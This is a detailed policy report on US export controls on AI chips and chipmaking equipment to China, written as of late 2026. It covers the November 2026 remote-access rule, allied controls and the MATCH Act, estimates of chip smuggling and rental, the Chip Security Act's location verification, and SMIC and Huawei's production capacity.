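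The November 2026 rule removed that option. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the change as giving the US government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, designers can no longer use either version of the transistor test if they are located or have an ultimate parent in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or if they are in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia and dividing a large AI chip into pieces that each pass the test. A Singaporean designer can still apply for approval unless it has a Chinese parent.

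### One chip through the test

Suppose a company in Shenzhen, which is not on the Entity List, designs a chip that detects faulty goods on a production line. It wants TSMC to make the chip at 7 nm and send it to China. The chip has an area of 300 square millimetres and 90 million transistors per square millimetre, for a total of 27 billion transistors. Its TPP is 1,000.

BIS presumes that the chip is restricted because it is made at 7 nm. Its designer is Chinese and so cannot be approved or authorised. Before 19 November 2026, TSMC could have packaged the chip in Taiwan, confirmed that its 27 billion transistors were below the 30 billion limit, and shipped it without a licence. Now TSMC needs a licence despite the low transistor count. The table shows how the licence requirement changes with the design and packaging.

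| Version of the chip | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| One processor, packaged by TSMC in Taiwan | no licence needed | licence needed |
| Two processors in one package (54 billion transistors) | licence needed | licence needed |
| One processor, packaged by a company not on BIS's list | licence needed | licence needed |
| Redesigned for planar 28 nm | outside the rule | outside the rule |

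Packaging can determine whether a product is restricted. One of these processors, with a TPP of 1,000, is below every performance limit, but two in one package have a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of 3.3, which makes the product a restricted AI chip under the 2023 thresholds.

The single-processor version is harder to justify. Nvidia could sell China a chip with a TPP of 1,000 without a licence, yet TSMC now needs one to make the same chip for a Chinese designer. BIS accepts this inconsistency because a foundry cannot reliably measure performance. Chinese companies may also need American permission to get advanced phone and car processors from Taiwan, although these have little to do with training AI models. Thompson's argument that China would spare Taiwan's factories while it needed their chips therefore depends partly on how many of these licences BIS grants.

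### What allied governments restrict themselves

American rules apply to foreign companies only where American technology is involved, and allied governments dislike being told what their companies may sell. Washington has therefore also asked those governments to pass their own controls. None of the four governments in the table has copied the American system in full.

| Government | Main controls under its own law | Where it is looser than the US |
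|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Has let no EUV machine go to China since 2019. Requires licences for advanced immersion DUV machines since September 2023, two older models since September 2024, and more measuring and inspection equipment since April 2025 | ASML may service machines in advanced Chinese factories and sell some DUV machines to China |
| Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023 | Tokyo Electron may service machines in advanced Chinese factories |
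| South Korea | Controls transfers of listed chip technology under a law in force since 2007 | Had no ban of its own on HBM sales when the US imposed one in December 2024 |
| Taiwan | Protects manufacturing technology at 14 nm and below since December 2023. Requires permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 | Has no presumption that an advanced-node chip is a restricted AI chip |

South Korea's and Taiwan's looser laws matter less because US foreign direct product rules already cover Korean HBM and Taiwanese foundries. In December 2024 BIS used a similar rule to control chipmaking machines made abroad, but it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had their own controls. Differences between Dutch, Japanese and American law therefore matter more.

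The most important difference between the US and allied limits is in servicing. A lithography machine needs constant calibration and new parts, and ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' factories. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing machines in Chinese factories that make advanced-node chips, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors are not, according to ChinaTalk. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), a briefing in favour of closing this gap, reports that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands, the kind used to make SMIC's 7 nm chips.

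### How the MATCH Act would press the allies

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking machines and servicing. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls itself through the foreign direct product rule, which it could apply because Dutch and Japanese machines contain American technology. Washington used the same rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC, but the act would extend its use to allies' equipment makers and a whole class of machines.

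The original bill would have banned sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It also named five Chinese chipmakers, which NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* lists as SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. Chinese factories also use immersion machines to make 28 nm chips for cars and household appliances. A countrywide ban would therefore have affected chips well outside the 16/14 nm limit that BIS set in 2022, though it would still have been far from decoupling.

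The version in the defence bill that the House leadership released on 8 December is softer. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can currently buy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to argue against the measure, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). His government says the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said allies should consult each other and agree on such limits.

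The United States has lost such a dispute before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen again, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years and the bill threatens the profits of a few companies rather than a country's energy supply. Washington also has more leverage than it had in 1982, because ASML cannot build its machines without American parts. The Dutch government could order ASML to keep serving China but could not replace those parts.

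### Lost revenue and Chinese substitutes

Equipment makers object that controls reduce their sales and help create future competitors. IO+ reports that Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, argued that if China could not buy the machines, it would eventually develop them itself. Companies that lose Chinese sales also have less to spend on the next generation of machines, while Chinese toolmakers gain customers who previously preferred foreign equipment.

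How convincing this is depends on the machine. ChinaTalk judges Chinese tools for etching (cutting patterns into the wafer) and deposition (adding thin layers of material) to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. Chinese producers might struggle to supply enough of them quickly, but a ban would mostly shift sales from Tokyo Electron and its American competitors to Chinese companies. But China has no comparable replacement for ASML's best DUV lithography machines. If the existing ones stopped working, advanced chipmaking in China could stall for years.

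It is uncertain whether the machines would stop working without servicing. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) expects that an end to servicing could make the machines Huawei relies on obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think such tools would fail within a year. ChinaTalk's own analysis is more cautious, noting that most of the engineers who maintain the machines in China are Chinese and that local factories could hire them if ASML left. Parts are harder to replace. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and they come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop these companies from delivering lasers, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply some instead.

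Supporters of the bill answer both parts of the objection. They point out that American toolmakers have already given up servicing work that their foreign competitors still do, so common rules would at least spread the lost revenue evenly. They also want to slow the Chinese toolmakers whose tools could serve as substitutes. A draft of the bill, the US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), states that equipment makers in adversary countries should not benefit from American or allied technology or components. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), by Senate sponsor Pete Ricketts, describes the target as "chokepoint" equipment that China cannot build for itself.

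That description is a sensible test, and it favours a narrower law than the one Congress first considered. The supporters have the better argument on lithography, because Huawei's loss of TSMC in 2020 had already given Beijing a strong reason to seek its own machines, and continued sales help Chinese factories while it does so. The equipment makers are more persuasive on etching and deposition, where a ban would cost them revenue and deny China much less.

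## Third countries, rented computing and smuggling

US limits on selling AI chips to China have never fully kept Chinese companies from using them. Until November 2023, these companies could buy chips through subsidiaries in other countries without a special licence, and until November 2026 they could generally rent them legally in foreign data centres. They could also get chips illegally in China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. Arguments about war that treat China as cut off since 2022 therefore overstate how much access it had lost before late 2026.

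### Chinese subsidiaries and the AI Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 rule depended on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy chips that its parent in Shanghai could not. In November 2023 BIS began to require a licence for any buyer, wherever it was located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so sellers had to find out who owned their customers.

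In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that varied by country. Eighteen close allies would have kept almost free access. Most other countries would have faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips over three years, with an extra allowance for data centres that BIS had approved. The cap would have limited how many chips a country like Malaysia could accumulate, whoever used them.

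The rule would also have controlled the unpublished weights of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Training Grok 4 took about five times as many operations.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies and allied governments had protested against its effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement without settling what it would contain. The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, along with the control on model weights.

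The long pause created confusion about subsidiaries. In January 2025 BIS had moved part of the 2023 requirement into a section of the regulations that the Diffusion Rule rewrote. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could conclude that they were again free to sell to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which BIS stated that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force throughout and that the pause covered only the newer, worldwide requirements. Anyone who had sold restricted chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence had therefore broken the law.

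BIS also reminded companies how to report their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. But the guidance let genuine data-centre operators continue, until further notice, to use and service the chips they already had.

### Renting chips abroad

A company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over a network, so no hardware enters China. Grunewald notes that this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting a "path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports.

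A single rental company could supply a great deal of computing this way. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. By comparison, Grunewald estimated in early November 2026 that all of mainland China had received only about 40,000 H200s under the new licences. That estimate may be low, since Nvidia's sales figures a week later implied about 80,000 in a single quarter, but the comparison still shows that much of China's supply comes from outside the H200 licences.

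Nvidia itself had begun to limit rentals by early November. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company set its partners a quota of 51% for non-Chinese customers.

Congress has tried to address renting through the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use of controlled chips. The House passed one version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate, and another in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds support in both parties but resistance from industry groups and foreign governments, which are wary of giving the United States such broad power over a cross-border service. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill's aim, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too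 narrowly.

### The November 2026 rule

The administration issued a rule on 19 November 2026, before the Senate had acted. The rule controls renting indirectly, by making permission to export a chip depend on who will use it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

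An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China or the other embargoed countries. The limit applies to the combined power of the chips that serve those companies. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H200s that fits under the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The limit of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s. Dividing it by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, those chips would take 97 days to train Llama 3 and 21 years to train Grok 4. The limit therefore allows research and modest services but rules out training a frontier model at any one site.

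BIS applies the limit to the combined total of chips in "linked" data centres, meaning ones that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Sites without such links count separately, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of several sites. That would help it serve users, because each copy of a model can answer requests by itself, but it would help much less with training, in which the chips constantly exchange results.

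The obligation also applies after the first sale. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it was not involved in the original export. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) notes that operators must meet reporting and due-diligence conditions.

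A separate part of the rule covers five countries where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sending any advanced AI chip there now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The table applies both parts to invented cases, using Germany as an example of a country outside the five.

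| Use of the chips | TPP for Chinese companies | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H200s in Germany, rented to a Chinese company for training | 7.9 million | no |
| 1,000 H200s in Germany, rented to a Chinese company for training | 15.8 million | yes |
| Two linked German sites, each renting 500 H200s to Chinese companies | 15.8 million | yes |
| 1,000 H200s in Germany that recommend products for a Chinese online shop | 15.8 million | no, under conditions |
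| 1,000 H200s for a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | none | yes |
| 1,000 H200s for an American company's site in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | none | no, but with reports |

The fifth case is the hardest to defend, because a Malaysian company must ask Washington for permission even if it has never served a Chinese customer, while an American competitor in the same country need not. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the choice of these five. BIS has also threatened penalties, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore was reviewing the rule on 17 November, two days before it took effect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*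 (2026). Beijing has called the controls "economic coercion".

The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements on the legality of rentals before the rule "contestable". The question matters to companies that built data centres for Chinese tenants when the practice seemed lawful. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

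The rule quickly affected trade. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. Policy may tighten further. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow data centres to go to other countries "because China will take all of them", but he gave no details and said he had not yet briefed his own officials.

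Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. On 12 November, a group of senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to make clear that BIS can control foreign use of computers in the United States.

### How many chips reach China illegally

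Smugglers do not report their sales, so analysts infer the quantity from trade statistics, company records and court cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares two governments' records of the same trade. The largest estimate comes from *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip supply chain. Grunewald also reports a figure that two acquaintances of a former Megaspeed executive gave to The Information, a technology news site.

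| Source | What it counts | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz | servers from Malaysia, 2024–25 | China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, Malaysia $0.6 billion of exports | over $3 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | suspect server trade in 2026 | public trade statistics and average prices | at least about $11 billion |
| Patel and colleagues | all restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China | a model that tracks chips from production to destination | more than 1.5 gigawatts |
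| Grunewald | shipments that one person allegedly helped arrange | two people who know her | about 240,000 chips, at least $7.5 billion |

The trade data support the claim that smuggling is large but do not show how large. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sent them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's statistics and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. This helps explain why China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, and the difference alone does not prove that any of the trade was illegal. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues infer that many of the machines contain AI chips because their average price in the Indonesian and Malaysian data is $350,000 to $450,000, far above that of an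 ordinary server.

SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts measures the electricity the chips would draw, and excludes the H20 and other chips that Nvidia designed to fit the rules. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and draws 1.1 gigawatts, so at the same ratio 1.5 gigawatts would run the equivalent of about 950,000 H100s. The real number of chips could differ a good deal, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

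SemiAnalysis reached its estimate of close to a million smuggled chips by finding that factories ship many more AI chips than known data centres outside China contain. That gap could also include chips in storage, in transit or in unreported data centres. The estimate relies partly on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells access to the underlying model, so outsiders cannot easily check it. The alleged shipments of 240,000 chips would make up only about a quarter of the total, if they were similar to H100s. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is re-exports from the United States, which the Asian trade data would mostly miss. It is reasonable to conclude that smuggling has brought China hundreds of thousands of chips, but the higher figure depends on one firm's model.

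Chinese universities and AI developers may be using the chips. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify acquisitions by Chinese universities as one likely route. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Researchers have also found signs that Chinese models used Blackwell chips, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). These signs alone cannot show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad.

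Prosecutors have pursued a small part of this trade. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025, involving chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received servers worth at least about $2.5 billion. Grunewald calculates that these servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, a large share of the few hundred megawatts of capacity in all of Thailand's data centres. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, has pleaded not guilty to charges of running a smuggling operation.

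### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to locate even a known customer's chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of its 136,000 chips. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. US officials suspect that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed categorically denies. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Jensen Huang has said it counted every one.

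The investigation was slow. According to a joint statement reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. American agents and Singapore police then carried out checks in Singapore, and the Justice Department took over the criminal side. As of November 2026, the public record contained no charges against Megaspeed.

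Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed, while Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a rupture with China. Grunewald cites reports that Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials on the case before the Justice Department took it over, and House Democrats have asked for records of any such contact. The departments' statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

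Patel and colleagues believe that Huang's resignation on 12 November was directly tied to smuggling, but this is their inference. The episode's clearest effect on enforcement was to make the case the centre of political attention in Washington just as the administration issued the remote-access rule.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has considered adding to the annual defence bill, is meant to spare investigators from searching warehouses for diverted chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or regular inspections. Companies would have to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm a chip's location or when there was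 evidence of tampering.

One option is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A response from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A busy network can also delay a response, so a slow one does not prove that the chip is in China, and someone still has to investigate when a check fails.

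To allow for doubts about feasibility, the bill requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. This protects manufacturers from impossible demands, but it also lets the Commerce Department settle for a weak mechanism. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill mentions "periodic" inspections, which would give an operator time to prepare, rather than surprise ones.

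A security mechanism can also make buyers distrust the chips. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts that China's internet regulator has already called some American graphics processors a security risk and asked about US government backdoors in them. A chip that reports its location on Washington's orders would strengthen that suspicion, and buyers in other countries might share it. How serious this objection is depends on the mechanism the department chooses, because a check that only answers timed messages is much less intrusive than one that can read data or disable the chip.

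Rehman mainly objects to the bill's slow timetable. The May 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require the first mechanisms, and the committee's version gives it a year. The department would also have two years from the law's passage to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chose to require them, up to two more to do so. If the committee's version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might start only in December 2027 and the stronger ones in December 2030. Even a perfect location check would not stop Chinese customers from renting chips abroad, because a chip in Malaysia used by a customer in Beijing is still where its owner says it is.

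## What China can manufacture for itself

China can make its own AI chips, but it makes far fewer than Nvidia, and they are less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. SMIC has no EUV machines, which keeps it several generations behind TSMC, and Chinese memory makers have barely started to produce HBM.

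### Printing 7 nm chips with DUV machines

In a single exposure, SMIC's DUV machines can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, measured from the middle of one line to the middle of the next. The finest parts of a 7 nm chip need lines at half that distance or less. Factories make them by a method called self-aligned patterning:

1. The machine prints lines 80 nm apart.
2. The factory coats the sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line itself. This leaves two thin walls in place of each line, and the walls are 40 nm apart.
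3. Repeating step 2 on the walls gives lines 20 nm apart.
4. The machine exposes the wafer again, sometimes several times, to cut the long lines into the pieces that the circuit needs.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 and found that SMIC uses one round of this halving for some layers and two for others. SMIC makes this phone processor with its newest process, N+3, which it also uses for Huawei's latest AI chips. To form the transistors' fins, SMIC appears to print lines 128 nm apart and halve the distance twice, to 32 nm. The finest wires are 32.5 nm apart and also need two rounds. The wires in the next two layers are 38 to 40 nm apart and need one.

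SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process. TSMC achieves N6's density with wires about 40 nm apart. SMIC needs more masks and more processing steps to reach its density, so each wafer takes longer to make and there are more chances for error. The gaps between N+3's finest wires are only about 10 nm wide, and a cut that lands a few nanometres off can ruin the circuit.

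TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classifies N+3, the process used to make the Kirin 9030, as a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm process, although some observers had taken the Kirin 9030 for a 5 nm chip. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, is about twice as dense as N+3.

### Yield

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, contains two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each. A standard wafer, 300 mm across, holds about 80 such dies, and the yield is the share of them that work.

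| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Two-die processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 12 |
| 60% | 48 | 24 |

A factory spends almost the same on a wafer no matter how many of its dies work, so the silicon in each processor costs twice as much when 30% of the dies work as when 60% do.

Larger dies have lower yields because one defect can ruin a whole die. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, the yield for other sizes is:

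yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35% for one of 400. Huawei built its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, probably for this reason. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so on the same assumptions a wafer would supply around 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs.

SMIC does not publish its yields. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that the bank forecast a 30% yield by the end of 2025, on 7,000 wafers a month that were mainly for Ascend chips. At 24 working dies per wafer, a year of production at that volume would supply 2 million dies, enough for a million 910Cs at two dies each.

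### Wafers and finished chips

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ at least threefold. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* projected that SMIC alone could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and called this projection conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000 a month. Nikkei's sources said Beijing wanted 100,000 within one to two years. Part of the difference between the estimates may be that factories produce fewer wafers than they could process.

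Even 20,000 wafers a month could supply almost 3 million two-die processors a year at a 30% yield if SMIC made nothing else, but SMIC also makes Huawei's phone chips and serves Huawei's competitors. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this shortage of manufacturing capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. A second producer, the Hua Hong group, is starting up. SMIC is licensing its two latest processes to Hua Hong on the government's orders, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and heise online, in *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, expects Hua Hong to produce several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

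Estimates of how many chips Huawei finished in 2025 also differ. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, as The Decoder reported, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000.

The table includes four figures for 2026 besides Epoch AI's. The first is McGuire's, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025). The second is from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as cited in testimony on the Hudson Institute's website. The third is from Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, and the fourth is from Bloomberg's sources, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*.

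| Estimator | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascends | under 4% of Nvidia's |
| McGuire | 2 million, on "very aggressive" assumptions | about 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s | 1–2% of US output |
| Perry World House | 750,000 of the newest chips | under 1% of US competitors' |
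| Bloomberg's sources | a plan for 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies in all | not given |

These figures measure different things, and some exclude older chips, but in all of them Huawei's output is at most a few per cent of the American total.

### Memory and the foreign stockpile

Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. Before US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. Huawei also had more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, which The Decoder says it obtained by getting around US export controls. SemiAnalysis expected those dies to run out within nine months.

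Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses. The 950PR and 950DT are versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or freed up by smuggling in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
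| 950DT | 80,000 | foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. They account for over 40% of the computing power, because a 910C has a higher rated speed than a 950. Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and calls the result speculative.

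Huawei adapts to its HBM shortage by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR processes the user's request. This step depends mainly on arithmetic, so the chip can use slower memory. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answer.

CXMT's progress with HBM may be slower than Epoch AI assumed in September. Epoch's model has CXMT's HBM wafer starts rising from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. But in late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the 950DT to bring their own HBM. Huawei would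 be unlikely to do that if it had enough memory, so the estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM, with a connection to the processor twice as wide as that of HBM4, the newest standard type. Peddie reports that Huawei researchers will describe the design at a conference in February 2027, but we cannot infer from this when a factory could produce it in quantity.

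Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, the total computing power of the chips it makes would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling could not close the gap, since even smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China supplied to Huawei in 2028 would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's total and would cost over $40 billion.

### EUV machines and stacked chips

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a Shenzhen laboratory. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI expects no usable Chinese machine until after 2030. The prototype still needs extremely accurate mirrors, and a factory needs machines that run reliably day and night.

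Until then, SMIC can keep refining its DUV processes. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5 nm process. They expect it to be harder to develop than N+3 because more of the wiring would need its spacing halved twice.

Huawei's other plan is to stack one layer of transistors on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. The factory joins two finished dies face to face through tiny copper pads. The export controls don't cover most of the machines for this step. Huawei reports that its first phone chip with partly stacked circuits, from 2026, has 54% more transistors per unit of area.

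Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both dies in a pair have to work, and fewer large dies do. At a yield of 70%, about half of all pairs work (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Epoch AI calculates a yield of 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres, which means only about 1% of pairs would work. Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

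### Huawei's chips and clusters against Nvidia's

The next table compares the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. The prices are Epoch AI's rough assumptions.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations a second (4-bit) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | 1,600 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Price | not given | $20,000 | $40,000 |
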